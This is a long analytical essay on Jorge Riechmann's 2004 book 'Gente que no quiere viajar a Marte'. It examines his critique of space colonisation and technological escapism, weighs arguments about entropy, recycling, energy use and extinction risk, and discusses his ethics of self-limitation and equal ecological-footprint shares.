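# Jorge Riechmann's "Gente que no quiere viajar a Marte" and the critique of technological escapism

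## What is the book, and what does it argue?

*Gente que no quiere viajar a Marte* ("People who do not want to travel to Mars") is a collection of essays by the Spanish philosopher and poet Jorge Riechmann. The Madrid publisher Los Libros de la Catarata published it in 2004. The book is about the limits that a finite planet places on economic growth and those that come with being a mortal animal. Riechmann argues that colonising space and remaking human beings by technical means are two ways of trying to escape these limits. He instead recommends self-limitation (*autolimitación*), the deliberate choice by a person or society to use less power or fewer resources than it could.

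### The author, the book and the lecture behind it

Riechmann, born in Madrid in 1962, has published poetry since the 1980s and translated René Char and Heiner Müller into Spanish. He is also a professor of moral philosophy. According to the author note in his *Un lugar que pueda habitar la abeja* (2021), he has written some thirty books of essays, alone or with others, on environmental ethics and political ecology. At the time of the Mars book, he held a post at the University of Barcelona, worked as a researcher for an institute of the trade union Comisiones Obreras, and sat on the council of Greenpeace. He later moved to the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid.

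Riechmann is an ecosocialist. He explained in *Tratar de comprender* (2013) that socialism aims for labour to stop being a commodity and for the economy to meet everyone's needs equally, and that ecosocialism adds that production must be ecologically sustainable. He has not softened his views since, and in November 2026 El Salto's *¿La tecnología nos salvará del desierto?* included his criticism of "techno-enthusiasts" who think Spain can use the climate crisis to become an economic power.

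*Gente que no quiere viajar a Marte* (Los Libros de la Catarata, 2004) is a 247-page book subtitled "Essays on ecology, ethics and self-limitation". Librarians have filed it under capitalism, economic growth, resource management, religion and psychology, which fairly reflects its range. Salvador López Arnal describes ten chapters between a prefatory note, "The negative utopia of capital", and a closing reflection in *100 (+1) reseñas*, a collection of reviews he wrote mostly for the magazine *El Viejo Topo*. The economist José Manuel Naredo wrote the prologue.

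Riechmann draws on philosophers including Hannah Arendt, Hans Jonas, Albert Camus and the Spanish Marxist Manuel Sacristán. He also draws on the poet Juan Ramón Jiménez, the filmmaker Pier Paolo Pasolini, and stories from the Kabbalah, Hasidism and Zen. Pages 132 to 138 explain basic thermodynamics. Near the end, Riechmann takes up an idea from Jonas and Günther Anders, a philosopher of the nuclear age, that people are not frightened enough of the dangers they have made.

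López Arnal liked the book very much. He praises its documentation and "reasoned passion", especially the pages on Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher of science whom he thought Spanish readers neglected. But he is a political ally of Riechmann, and he admits in the preface to his collection that he was sometimes too enthusiastic, so his praise is weak evidence of what readers who did not already agree with the book thought of it. He raises one serious objection, discussed below.

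The book grew out of a lecture on ecology, limits and the conquest of space that Riechmann gave at the Fundación César Manrique in Lanzarote on 18 September 2003. The foundation printed the text the next year, with English and German translations, as *Un adiós para los astronautas* (2004), "A farewell to astronauts". When Riechmann reprinted it in 2013, he noted in a footnote that the Mars book develops the same ideas at greater length. One section of the lecture has the book's title as its heading, and at least one passage, which López Arnal quotes from page 40 of the book, is almost word for word the same in both. The lecture is therefore a good guide to the book's main line of argument but a poorer guide to the rest, since Rescher and Jonas, for instance, do not appear in it.

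The book is also part of a series. López Arnal knew it as the third part of a "trilogy of self-containment", after *Un mundo vulnerable* (2000) and *Todos los animales somos hermanos* (2003). The trilogy became a pentalogy when Riechmann added *Biomímesis* (2006) and *La habitación de Pascal* (2009). In the order he gave in 2013, which differs from the order of publication, the Mars book is still third, between *Biomímesis* and *Todos los animales somos hermanos*. The poet and critic Enrique Falcón, reviewing *Futuralgia (Poesía reunida 1979-2000), de Jorge Riechmann* (2012), called the pentalogy "more than well known" in recent Spanish ecosocialist thought.

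Self-containment (*autocontención*) is the wider of Riechmann's two terms. On page 246 of the Mars book he explains it as consciously trying to moderate our *hybris*. He repeats the phrase in the 2013 preface, where ecological self-limitation is one part of a larger restraint that would also rule out genocide and wars with weapons of mass destruction. Riechmann calls the message of the whole series simple and very old. It is that limited beings in a limited biosphere who half ignore their limits, and half try to knock them down, will always cause grave disasters and also lose the good life possible for human beings. The prediction of disaster and the claim about the good life could each be true without the other, and the Mars book's argument depends on both.

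### Limits, and four ways of fleeing them

In the Lanzarote lecture, Riechmann starts from the claim that the central idea of ecologist thought is the idea of limit. He defines sustainability as living within the limits of ecosystems, but he uses "limit" in two senses. Ecological limits concern how much matter and energy an economy can draw from the planet and how much waste it can return. Human limits, which he usually groups under the word "finitude", include the fact that people die, make mistakes, and owe their existence to chance.

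On the ecological side, Riechmann argues against productivism, the view that an economy should keep expanding its output without end. He specifies in a parenthesis that he means growth in physical terms, not monetary ones, so at least this part of his criticism would not apply to an economy whose money value rose while its use of energy and materials stayed level. In the lecture, he uses an argument about energy and finite resources to try to show that a consistent productivist must regard the Earth as a disposable planet and then leave it.

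For the human side, Riechmann draws on the German-born political theorist Hannah Arendt, with whom the lecture also opens. Her book *The Human Condition* (1958) begins with the launch of the first artificial satellite the year before. She wrote that the modern age had begun by turning away from a god who was the father of men in heaven, and asked whether it must end with "an even more fateful repudiation of an Earth" that was the mother of all living creatures. She also saw the wish to escape from the Earth in attempts to create life in a test tube. The future human being whom scientists promised seemed to her possessed by "a rebellion against human existence as it has been given", eager to exchange a free gift for something self-made.

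Riechmann takes from Arendt both a diagnosis and a view about who should decide. Arendt did not doubt that science could carry out the exchange, but she thought that whether anyone should want it was a political question of the first order, which should not be left to professional scientists or professional politicians. Riechmann updates her list of powers (altering genomes, prolonging life, destroying the higher organisms, trying to leave the planet) and insists that the choices they create are political and moral rather than technical. He adds that people will have to answer her question in the first decades of the twenty-first century.

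He then generalises. Behind a good deal of modern technology he sees a single movement of flight, for which he coins the adjective *antropófugo*, "fleeing the human". It takes four forms in the lecture:

- People flee the limits to economic growth, by way of new energy sources such as nuclear fusion, or of nanotechnologies meant to defy the tendency of materials to degrade.
- They flee the planet, into the cosmos.
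- They flee human nature, by creating "post-humans" through genetic engineering and the merging of people with machines.
- They flee society, into cyberspace.

Riechmann says all of these amount to fleeing the human condition, above all its finitude. They also break with the older modern idea of progress, which imagined gradual improvement against a background that stayed the same. They would remove that background. He speaks of a possible exodus from the human and argues that it is neither inevitable nor desirable.

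The case for a single motive is strongest where the flight from Earth meets the flight from human nature, because some advocates join the two. The space scientist Robert Jastrow, for example, imagined minds housed in computers and free to wander among the stars. The evidence for the other pairings is thin. An engineer can work on fusion because she wants cheap electricity without carbon emissions, and feel no resentment about being mortal. On cyberspace, the lecture has little more than a footnote quoting the historian Bruce Mazlish, who thought that in computer-made worlds we transcend our animal nature, or at least believe that we do. Arendt was also more careful than Riechmann. She said she *suspected* that the wish to escape the human condition also lay behind the hope of living past a hundred, and Riechmann turns that suspicion into a thesis about four fields. He then contrasts a project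 of self-containment with one of technological self-transcendence, but concedes that this contrast is a first and very schematic approximation.

The list is incomplete even by Riechmann's own account, because the lecture goes on to describe a flight in the opposite direction, back towards the animal. Riechmann's example is John Zerzan, an anarchist from Oregon who places Eden before language, art and symbolic thought. Riechmann dismisses this position. He replies that nobody can cut language out of their own head, and that anyone who seriously proposes going back must first explain what would happen to the roughly 5.9 billion people whom a world without farming could not support. Environmentalists had spent thirty years denying that they wanted everyone back in the caves, and Zerzan's position fitted that caricature. The passage reappears on page 40 of the book, where Riechmann calls it reactionary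 to put the Golden Age in a past that nobody can reach.

Riechmann's attack on Zerzan helps clarify his own views. He describes the human being as a "frontier creature", neither animal nor god nor machine, and he thinks people run towards the beast or the angel because that position is uncomfortable. The attack also supports his claim that he is not an enemy of technology. He says in the lecture that living within limits doesn't require a fixed idea of where they lie or hostility to technology as such, and he expects better techniques and better social organisation to shift some of them.

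Riechmann does oppose what he calls *hybris*, or hubris, the Greek word for arrogant excess. He glosses it as something like "sacrilegious pride" and uses it to mean the refusal to recognise limits. The lecture contrasts two modern writers' views of it. Friedrich Nietzsche celebrated hubris as strength, and wrote that our whole attitude to nature, to God and to ourselves is now hubris. Aldous Huxley recalled that for the Greeks the avenging goddess Nemesis always followed hubris, and that people in the twentieth century had come to believe they could be insolent with impunity. Riechmann sides with Huxley, and gives Auschwitz, Hiroshima and Chernobyl as his reasons.

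López Arnal raises two possible objections to the call to cultivate limits. It may go against human nature, if we are the species of arrogance, whose essence is to cross every boundary, and a life lived within limits might be unbearably boring. He answers the second objection by saying that preventing ecological ruin and ending abject inequality would leave nobody idle, which seems right. To the first he replies only that talk of a fixed human nature is always risky. Riechmann, writing in 2013, concedes more, agreeing that we are the species of *hybris* and concluding that this is exactly why we need a deliberate project of self-containment.

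If excess is part of what human beings are, as Riechmann concedes, then a crewed ship to Mars looks less like a flight from the human condition than a typical expression of it. He can still call it a flight only if "the human condition" means finitude, that is, being mortal and fallible, and not the whole range of what people tend to do. This is mostly how he uses the phrase in the lecture. But he then cannot base his argument on human nature, and has to show that accepting finitude is better for us than fighting it.

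### Why people might not want to go to Mars

The title phrase comes late in the lecture, where Riechmann describes ecologists as people who feel no pressing need to build tourist hotels on the Moon and do not want to travel to Mars. He can see the attraction, and says he was an avid reader of science fiction as a teenager, but he is put off by all that would necessarily be lost in a cosmic expansion, if civilisation did not collapse first. López Arnal quotes the book's broader aim, which is to explore why the idea of a journey to Mars, taken both literally and as a symbol, does not much appeal to Riechmann or to many other people. Riechmann makes an exception for scientific knowledge of the cosmos and the solar system, which he considers valuable.

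The title means "People who do not want to travel to Mars", but two pieces about the book misstate the verb. López Arnal's review gives it as "go", and Lecturas Sumergidas' *Hay mucha desesperación en aceptar como válido el imposible de colonizar Marte* (2025) gives it as "live". "Live" is closer to the book's argument than "travel", since Riechmann criticizes settlement and the hope of a spare planet far more than any single voyage. The text discussed in 2025, which looks like an updated one, quotes the astrobiologist Esther Lázaro as saying that crewed missions may perhaps happen but large colonies are far from any real possibility.

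In the lecture, Riechmann says humanity should turn to an "inner adventure" "at least" for a good few generations, so he is not asking for a permanent ban on space travel. He repeats the qualification at the very end, where he borrows his farewell to the astronauts from a poem by Hans Magnus Enzensberger, who cares little for planets where no orange trees grow. Lecturas Sumergidas describes the proposal slightly differently, as putting off space ventures until people have put the situation on Earth in order. Unlike a delay of some generations, which ends by itself, this one might last for ever, depending on who judges whether the Earth is in order and how strictly.

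The lecture does not address a further difficulty. One would expect the ecological half of the argument to lead to a postponement, since resources are short and the biosphere is in danger, so other things come first, though one day they may not. But if leaving the Earth is a refusal of finitude, as the human half holds, and if refusing finitude keeps people from the good life open to them, then leaving will be as much of a mistake in three hundred years as it is today. Riechmann could answer that a society which had learned to accept its limits might travel for other reasons, such as curiosity. His exception for science leaves room for that answer, but he does not give it.

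## Why does Riechmann reject colonising space?

In the Lanzarote lecture, Riechmann begins his case with materials. He thinks an economy that uses more of them every year will exhaust the Earth and then have to look elsewhere, and that trying to go elsewhere could ruin the only planet people have. He came to this argument through a conversation about solar panels.

### The question at El Escorial

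In the summer of 2000, Riechmann helped to organise a university course on climate change at El Escorial, near Madrid. One of the speakers was Antonio Ruiz de Elvira, a climatologist and professor of physics at Alcalá de Henares. Ruiz de Elvira called the Earth a cage and feared that climate change would be a catastrophe. He did not expect people to become more frugal, so he put his hopes in a new source of energy. Solar panels would generate electricity to split seawater, producing hydrogen for fuel-cell vehicles.

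Riechmann reprints Ruiz de Elvira's estimate of the solar panels Spain would need to meet its energy needs using hydrogen. Ruiz de Elvira assumed that Spain needs 1,300 terawatt-hours a year. Making and using hydrogen wastes about half the energy, so the panels would have to produce 2,600 terawatt-hours. Panels work for some 2,000 hours a year, so Spain would need 1,300 gigawatts of capacity. At 100 watts per square metre, that takes 13,000 square kilometres, or 2.6% of Spain. He imagined a cost of 40 trillion pesetas (about €240 billion) over forty years.

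Riechmann did not dispute the sums, but he objected that in the medium and long term the problem was less energy than materials, which are subject to "inexorable entropy". Metals wear, corrode and scatter, and somebody has to gather them up again. He argued that nine or ten billion people could not all own a car, even a very light one that ran on hydrogen. By Riechmann's account, the answer confirmed his suspicion that Ruiz de Elvira's plan allowed for exploiting other planets when the Earth's materials ran down.

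The lecture gives only Riechmann's version of Ruiz de Elvira's answer. The one remark he quotes from the end of Ruiz de Elvira's talk is that keeping up population, comfort and short working hours would take massive amounts of energy. The idea of moving to other planets comes in Riechmann's paraphrase, so it is hard to know whether Ruiz de Elvira relied on space colonies or merely mentioned them. Riechmann needs him to have relied on them, because he presents him as the best example of the opposing side, a careful scientist who admits limits and still turns to space colonies.

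### Sunlight and mined stocks

Riechmann explains this through the history of energy. He borrows the historian E. A. Wrigley's contrast between organic economies, which live on what sunlight grows each year, and mineral economies, which rely on what they dig from the ground. A farming society cannot keep burning wood faster than its forests grow. With coal, the rate of extraction depends on technology and organisation, so output can grow exponentially for as long as the seams last. The first steam engines turned less than 1% of their heat into work, while people and animals turn 10 to 20% of the energy in their food into work. This inefficiency hardly mattered because the engines ran on coal, which people and animals cannot eat.

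Riechmann sees two options for industrial society. The first is to run on sunlight. Such a society could push back some limits, for instance by storing hydrogen, but it would need a steady-state economy, which keeps its use of energy and materials constant and within what ecosystems can renew and absorb. The second is to keep the mineral economy growing and mine beyond Earth once the planet's stocks run out. He concludes that a consistent productivist has no option but to expand into space.

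If growth must be both physical and endless, the Earth is certainly too small for it. But space helps the productivist much less than Riechmann supposes. If the use of materials grows by 2% a year, it doubles every 35 years. A second planet as rich as the Earth would therefore allow 35 more years of growth, and the next doubling would need two more planets. Mars has about a tenth of the Earth's mass, so by that crude measure it would add five years. Faster ships would not help for long either, because the volume of space that people can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually exceeds that.

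Leaving the Earth therefore does not make a productivist more consistent. This makes Riechmann's case against endless growth stronger than he made it, but it also weakens the link between growth and settling space. Anyone who wants to settle Mars needs a reason other than endless growth, and refuting productivism does not refute that reason.

Riechmann does not rule out growth in money terms, which could continue on Earth if economies decoupled it from their use of materials. Several rich countries have cut their carbon emissions while their economies grew, but the world's total use of materials has kept rising, and decoupling has not yet happened on the scale needed. Arias Domínguez (2024), in *La colonización espacial como síntoma*, adds that fossil fuels have met about 80% of the world's energy demand for decades, and that even optimistic studies of an all-renewable economy project no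 growth after the transition.

### Does entropy rule out recycling?

A well-known earlier version of Riechmann's worry about materials comes from Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-born economist who held that matter, like energy, inevitably degrades in use, so complete recycling is impossible. Romeiro and Sá Earp (2013) argue similarly in *The Entropy Law and the impossibility of perpetual economic growth* that every round of production and recycling must leave some matter and energy behind in the environment, or else the economy would be a perpetual-motion machine. *Thermodynamic Roots of Economics*, published by CASSE, a group that campaigns for a steady-state economy, makes the same claim.

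In *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth*, Ayres (1999) came to the opposite conclusion. He argued that an industrial society could recycle everything without violating the second law of thermodynamics if it had a large stockpile of inactive materials and an outside supply of exergy (energy that can do useful work), such as sunlight.

Ayres seems to be right about the physics. Under the second law, entropy cannot fall in an isolated system, but the Earth is not isolated because it takes in sunlight and gives off heat. The minimum work needed to extract a mole of a substance from a dilute mixture is roughly *RT* ln(1/*x*), where *x* is the substance's share of the mixture, *T* the temperature and *R* the gas constant. At room temperature, each tenfold dilution adds only about 5.7 kilojoules. Extracting a kilogram of copper scattered at one part per million therefore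 takes at least about half a megajoule, roughly the food energy in a large banana.

However, nobody gets near that minimum. To recover the kilogram of copper, someone has to process about a thousand tonnes of material, and that amount does grow tenfold with each tenfold dilution. Arias Domínguez correctly writes that the energy needed tends to infinity as the concentration tends to zero, but the theoretical minimum rises very slowly, and the energy needed in practice becomes prohibitive long before the minimum does. Metal is also lost each time it is recycled. If an economy recovers 95% of a metal each time, half of it is gone after about fourteen rounds, or after about 69 if the economy recovers 99%.

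Riechmann's question was reasonable, but "inexorable" is too strong because the sun supplies the Earth with energy that can power recycling. This does not support productivism, because recycling can only return materials an economy has already used, and a growing economy needs more than that every year. Ayres shows that the steady state Riechmann wants is possible.

The dispute is more awkward for Riechmann's own proposal. He says in the lecture that solar economies stay on the surface of the Earth, but solar panels and batteries are made from mined materials. Arias Domínguez cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the transition would multiply the extraction of nickel by 19 and of lithium by 42 within two decades, but the agency's figures cover only demand from clean-energy technologies, which started from a small base, so total mining would grow by less. Even so, an industrial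 society that ran on sunlight would need mining, at least until it had built up enough metal to recycle. Riechmann later took this more seriously. In a 2023 article with Adrián Almazán, which Arias Domínguez quotes, he points out that the devices last only 15 to 30 years and that making them depends on fossil fuels.

### The all-or-nothing wager

Riechmann also argues that trying to colonise space would be irrational even if it might succeed. Fossil fuels took hundreds of millions of years to form, and people can burn them only once. They can use them to convert to solar energy or to colonise space, but probably not both. (He wrote *seguramente*, "very probably", which the printed English translation renders as "certainly".) Converting to solar energy requires great social changes but no magical technology, whereas trying to colonise space risks everything, including the future of the species,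 because an Earth stripped of resources for the attempt could probably no longer support an advanced civilisation.

His evidence is the space shuttle, which he says burned 1.2 million litres of liquid hydrogen in the first two minutes of a single launch. This is probably too high, since the shuttle's tank held about 1.5 million litres and the engines took more than eight minutes to empty it. But even 1.2 million litres of liquid hydrogen weighs about 85 tonnes and holds about 10 terajoules of energy. The world uses about 20 terajoules every second, so this is half a second of world energy use. Shuttles would have to take off more than 600,000 times a year to use 1% of the world's energy, whereas there were about 260 attempts to reach orbit worldwide in 2024.

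Even a large colony would need only a small share of the world's energy. Arias Domínguez recalls Elon Musk's prediction that Mars would soon have a million inhabitants. If each of them needed a full shuttle-load of hydrogen, the total would equal about six days of world energy use. Cargo and the onward journey would add a great deal, but even a hundred times as much energy, spread over fifty years, would be about 3% of what the world uses. At that higher rate per person, moving a billion people would take some 1,600 years' worth of the world's present energy use. The wager therefore holds for evacuating the Earth, and perhaps for moving its industry, but not for a settlement of any size that has been proposed.

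Rocket fuel need not be fossil fuel either. Ruiz de Elvira's panels could make enough hydrogen for hundreds of thousands of shuttle-loads a year. A society that had completed its solar transition could power spaceflight with the sunlight it collects each year, which suggests finishing the transition first and going to space afterwards. This order fits the "at least for a few generations" in Riechmann's farewell better than an all-or-nothing choice does.

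Two of his other premises now look weak. He said in 2003 that oil was close to running out, but the world now produces more of it than it did then. The tighter limit is how much carbon dioxide the atmosphere can take, which he mentions only in passing. He also asked how anyone could reach other solar systems without travelling faster than light. Slower ships could reach them, though it would take a very long time, and Mars is in our own solar system.

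Riechmann was right, though, that leaving the planet is much harder than its promoters suggest. According to Arias Domínguez, NASA suggested in 2015 that there could be colonies on Mars in the 2030s. Starship, the rocket that Musk's company SpaceX is building for the purpose, first reached orbit in September 2026, and SpaceX cut that flight short for safety (Scripps News, *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time*, 2026). Two weeks later, Jones (2026) wrote in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that the rocket still had to demonstrate major capabilities before it could fly the planned missions to the Moon and Mars. The solar half of the wager has advanced faster. Wind and solar power supplied about 15% of the world's electricity in 2024, though electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use.

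Riechmann also argues from justice between generations. Sunlight arrives at a steady rate, so no generation can use up the next one's share. Burning fossil fuels "colonises" time in both directions, since it uses up the sunlight of the distant past and takes from people not yet born. He thinks expanding into space would do the same. It would if it ran down the Earth's stocks, but a modest programme that ran on solar hydrogen would take very little from anyone.

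### Colonisation as a symptom

If rockets use so little energy, their harm may lie in what people come to believe about them. Arias Domínguez, a philosopher at the Complutense University in Madrid, takes this view, drawing on the Mars book and on Riechmann's later work. He treats space colonisation as a symptom of *tecnolatría*, or technolatry, the faith that technoscience can solve any problem. He considers it far more an ideology than a project, and argues that it lets people avoid facing how far their economies have outgrown the planet. He borrows a comparison from a 2016 book by Riechmann. In the last months of the Second World War, Germans who were losing on every front could still believe in victory because they were sure their scientists were working on secret weapons. Arias Domínguez adds that the most famous of those weapons were rockets, and that they may have hastened the defeat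 by wasting resources.

Riechmann offers no evidence that people who hope for Mars do less about the climate. They might do more, or the two might be unrelated. Explaining why an idea attracts people also doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

Arias Domínguez also cites the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why we have seen no sign of other civilisations in so large a galaxy. The astrophysicist Adam Frank has suggested that every technological civilisation must either settle into a steady state or collapse. Riechmann wrote in 2022 that the civilisations that last may be content where they are. But extremely rare intelligent life would explain the silence equally well, so the silence is weak evidence for the argument. Arias Domínguez more or less grants this when he says that his moral does not depend on whether the theory is true.

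### The case for going

Stephen Hawking gave one of the weaker reasons for colonising space in a newspaper interview in January 2000. He said that if the human population kept doubling every forty years, people would eventually have to leave an overcrowded and polluted Earth. Riechmann replied in a footnote that the premise was false. Population growth had peaked at 2.04% a year in the late 1960s and fallen to 1.35% by 2000, and the United Nations expected it to reach 0.8% by 2025–2030. Growth is now about 0.85%, close to that forecast. Emigration would not solve the problem anyway, because about 190,000 people would have to leave every day just to keep the Earth's population level.

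Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, gives two better reasons for colonising space. Space could hold many more people with lives worth living, and settlements could protect humanity against extinction. The first reason appeals only to those who think it is good to create additional happy people, and Kovic warns that life in the colonies might be miserable, at least for a time.

The second does not depend on such a view. Suppose that in any given century there is a 1% chance that some catastrophe kills everyone on Earth, and the same chance for a colony. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same century is one in ten thousand, a reduction in risk that few other projects could match.

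But the colony would have to survive without any help from Earth, and no such colony exists. The physicist Tom Murphy, in Do the Math's *Space as a Window*, compares a stay on the International Space Station to a very expensive camping trip, with all the air, water and food brought from home. Nobody lives permanently even at the South Pole, where there is air to breathe. Arias Domínguez adds that no plausible disaster would leave the Earth worse than Mars, because the Earth would still have its gravity, its magnetic field and most of its atmosphere. Survivors in sealed shelters on Earth would therefore have an easier time than colonists on Mars. A colony would offer better protection only against a danger that could reach every shelter on Earth but not the colony.

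Kovic also argues that money and effort spent directly on preventing catastrophes may protect more people than a colony would, and that the rapid technical progress colonies require could create new dangers. He still supports colonisation, provided people work to reduce its risks.

In *We the Living*, Milan Ćirković (2026), an astronomer in Belgrade, dismisses a different kind of doubt, raised by critics who ask which part of humanity a colony would save. He says nobody asks whom a lifeboat is for during a shipwreck, or asked which humanity would benefit from the eradication of smallpox. An existential catastrophe would destroy all of humanity, so he thinks it makes no more sense to ask this about a colony. He also argues that people would benefit without going, as they benefit from the Bolshoi Ballet without dancing in it, and that a colony might help the survivors of a lesser disaster to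 rebuild.

He is right that the survival of the species could be worth something regardless of who survives, but his analogies prove less than he thinks. Ending smallpox protected people everywhere, whereas a colony would do nothing for the billions who died on Earth. It would save only a few thousand people from a catastrophe that threatens everyone, so it is fair to ask who they would be.

None of this applies to Riechmann, who says "we" as freely as Ćirković does and also worries about the future of the species. They disagree about which course endangers it. Ćirković himself says the natural first question about a refuge is whether it works, and Riechmann answers that space will not work as one for the foreseeable future.

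They may also differ over how far ahead to look. Riechmann says that sustainability is about the next several generations and that wanting to last for ever would be hubris, which gives little reason to insure against remote dangers. Yet he also quotes, with apparent approval, the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan, who thought that humanity should plan for ten thousand years. If the risk of extinction were 1% a century, humanity's chance of surviving that long on one planet would be about 37%. Over such a period a settlement beyond Earth would be well worth having, if it could work, and waiting a hundred years to build it would add only about one percentage point to the risk.

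## What does self-limitation ask of people and societies?

Riechmann asks individuals to accept that they will die and societies to share out what the planet can provide. People who expect their descendants to settle other planets also have to decide how to live on this one in the meantime.

### Accepting finitude

In his Lanzarote lecture, Riechmann makes the ethical argument that anyone who truly accepts being fallible will not daydream about perfect technology, and anyone who accepts being mortal will not look to technology for transcendence. He argues that people who reject these limits also lose the kind of fulfilment open to finite beings. His motto comes from the Greek poet Pindar, who told his soul not to aspire to immortal life but to concentrate on what it could do. In a footnote, Riechmann adds that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum located the peculiar beauty of human excellence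 in its vulnerability.

Riechmann does not explain why fulfilment should depend on finitude, but we can guess the reason. Someone whom nothing can hurt has no use for courage, and someone with endless time gives nothing up by spending twenty years on a child or a book. An immortal life might lack much of what we admire in mortal ones. This is an argument against abolishing finitude, but it gives little reason to oppose extending life, because a person who lives to 110 still faces death and can still be brave.

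Riechmann also draws on the Greek-French philosopher and psychoanalyst Cornelius Castoriadis. Castoriadis thought the deepest question for human beings was how to accept that they are mortal, individually and collectively, and that their lives have meaning anyway. He believed the West had replaced religion with a myth of endless progress. Riechmann remarks that ecologists usually call death "entropy", and concludes that the dominant culture must accept death to learn to live in this world.

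But death is unavoidable, whereas people can choose how much copper their economy uses. Someone can accept death and still fly to Thailand every winter, or fear it and never own a car. Accepting mortality might make people more frugal on average, but Riechmann offers no evidence that it does.

Riechmann also makes a more inviting argument, that our civilisation needs intensity rather than growth. He compares a fat, tasteless greenhouse strawberry with a wild one. There are not enough wild strawberries for eight billion people, but friendship and music use very little energy, and people can prefer them without settling their view of death.

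### Making room for others

Self-limitation also benefits others. Riechmann explains this through *tsimtsum*, an idea of the sixteenth-century Jewish mystic Isaac Luria, which he thinks probably grew out of the expulsion of the Jews from Spain. In Luria's account, God was originally everything and had to contract to make room for the world. Riechmann concludes that only those who limit themselves can let others exist, and perhaps welcome them. He also tells the story of a young Hasidic master who could foresee the future and begged God to take the gift away.

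An image like this cannot prove that anybody ought to withdraw, and a doctrine about the creation will not persuade someone who doubts that whales have any claim on us. The image does help us see that when one party is strong enough to take all the room, the others depend on its restraint. But it is too strong to say that other species can survive only through our restraint. Elephants did well for most of history because people were few and poorly armed.

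The comparison has a more important flaw, because God withdrew alone and nobody else could move into the space. When one country burns less oil, the price falls and another country may burn more. Leaving room for whales or for the poor therefore requires an agreement about who may use that room.

Luria's God also did not depend on the world, whereas people depend on one another and on other species. In *¿Cómo cambiar hacia sociedades sostenibles?*, an essay written a few years after the lecture, Riechmann calls human interdependence the most important consequence of living on a finite planet. He compares it to moving from a house on the prairie into a block of flats, with its tedious residents' meetings. In his book *Simbioética* (2022), he extended this ethics to the rest of life, since humans exist only through symbiosis with other organisms. This gives people a selfish reason to make room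 for other species, but only for those they need. That reason applies better to pollinators than to blue whales, so for the whales Riechmann has to rely on his older view that animals matter morally in themselves.

### Managing demand and redesigning industry

In the same essay, Riechmann draws on the ecological economist Herman Daly's observation that humanity has moved from an "empty" world into a "full" one. He thinks people use too much in total, design their technology badly, waste energy and materials, have lost control of technoscience and share wealth very unequally. His remedies are demand management, biomimesis, eco-efficiency, precaution and equality. He says only eco-efficiency fits easily with capitalism, which is why companies and governments tend to reduce sustainable development to it.

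Under demand management, a government would work out what the biosphere can provide and absorb, then adjust demand to fit, rather than try to supply whatever people will want. Planners already do this with water and energy, and Riechmann would extend it to transport, meat, fish and minerals. He considers consumer sovereignty out of date but wants to preserve as much freedom of choice as possible. He suggests taxing destructive activities that governments now subsidise, by his figures, with $700 billion a year. A tax would let people decide whether to give up flights or steak, though it would hit the poor hardest unless the government returned the money to them.

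Biomimesis means redesigning industry on the model of ecosystems, which run on sunlight and reuse their waste. Riechmann's example of good design is green chemistry, which aims to make compounds that do little harm and break down after use. He argues that in a full world, poisons always come back to us. Nature is a good model for recycling, but imitating it doesn't make a substance safe, since bacteria and plants make some of the deadliest poisons known. Chemists still have to test whether a substance is toxic and how long it lasts.

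### Equal shares

In an appendix printed with the lecture, Riechmann estimates how much restraint fairness would require. He uses the ecological footprint, which Mathis Wackernagel and William Rees developed in the 1990s to measure the area of productive land and water that people need to supply their resources and absorb their waste. Dividing the world's productive area equally gives each person about 1.5 hectares of land and 0.5 of sea. After setting some aside for wildlife, Riechmann arrives at a fair share of 1.7 hectares.

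He then proposes a stricter "fifty-fifty" principle, under which humanity would leave half of all ecological space to other living beings. He does not calculate the share per person, but halving two hectares would leave one hectare each.

| | Average footprint around 2000 (hectares) | Change to reach 1.7 hectares | Change to reach 1 hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2.3 | −26% | −57% |
| Europe | 5.0 | −66% | −80% |
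| United States | 9.6 | −82% | −90% |
| Africa | 1.4 | +21% | −29% |

If each person's share were 1.7 hectares, the rich would have to cut back and the average African would gain, but at one hectare the average African would have to cut back too. Riechmann asks whether making room for other species would harm the weakest people. He answers that organic farmland can also shelter wildlife, so it should count partly towards the half left to nature, and that Spain might need to turn only 15 or 20% of its land into national parks. He admits that he made these figures up. The principle therefore needs much more work before anyone could apply it without hurting the people whom equal shares should help.

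Equal shares among human beings are easier to defend. Riechmann argues that the needs of people in cold countries might justify a two-to-one ratio in energy use, but not the hundred-to-one ratio between the United States and Bangladesh. He also calculates that meeting the extra needs of disabled people would take little more energy. In the 1990s the average American used as much energy as 75 people working around the clock would supply, so replacing all the bodily work of a completely paralysed person would add one seventy-fifth, or 1.3%. This figure is surely too low because it leaves out medical care, but even ten times as much would be small compared with the gap between rich and poor countries.

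These figures are old, but newer ones still imply large cuts for the rich. The Global Footprint Network, which publishes the accounts, now puts the world average at about 2.6 hectares per person and the available area at about 1.5, down largely because a third more people share it. People would now have to cut their footprints by an average of about 42% to reach an equal share, even with nothing set aside for wildlife. Americans still use roughly eight hectares each.

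The main criticism of the footprint is about how it counts carbon. Carbon dioxide makes up about 60% of the world total, and analysts convert it into the area of forest needed to absorb it. Without this hypothetical forest, the footprint falls from 2.6 hectares to about one, well within the limit. Linus Blomqvist and colleagues made this point in 2013 and added that the measure can barely detect the overuse of farmland. Rees and Wackernagel replied that carbon dioxide is real waste and that any damage they leave out makes the true footprint larger.

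Both sides have a point. An American could make much of Riechmann's 82% cut by switching to clean energy, without living on 82% less of everything. But the footprint leaves out the depletion of metals, which at El Escorial had worried Riechmann more than energy did. A 1994 study he cites handles this better by treating each resource separately. Its researchers estimated that, to reach equal and sustainable shares, Europeans would have to cut their use of wood by 15%, of primary energy by half and of aluminium by 90%.

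Riechmann has since become more drastic. In *Autolimitarnos para que pueda existir el otro* (2021), he calls for rapid degrowth, meaning less use of energy and materials, together with unprecedented social levelling. He says that sustainable societies cannot include private cars. He also says that the European Union alone probably takes up all the ecological space on Earth, but by the footprint accounts its share is about a sixth. He relies on a study that uses planetary boundaries instead, but his claim is still much stronger than the footprint accounts he had used before would support.

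### Hubris, and who decides

Riechmann considers sustainability over a horizon of several generations. This answers the objection that sustainability could itself be hubris, because it expects human societies to reproduce themselves forever in a universe where everything decays. He says that the Earth's disappearance in five billion years is no reason to hasten our own end in the next hundred.

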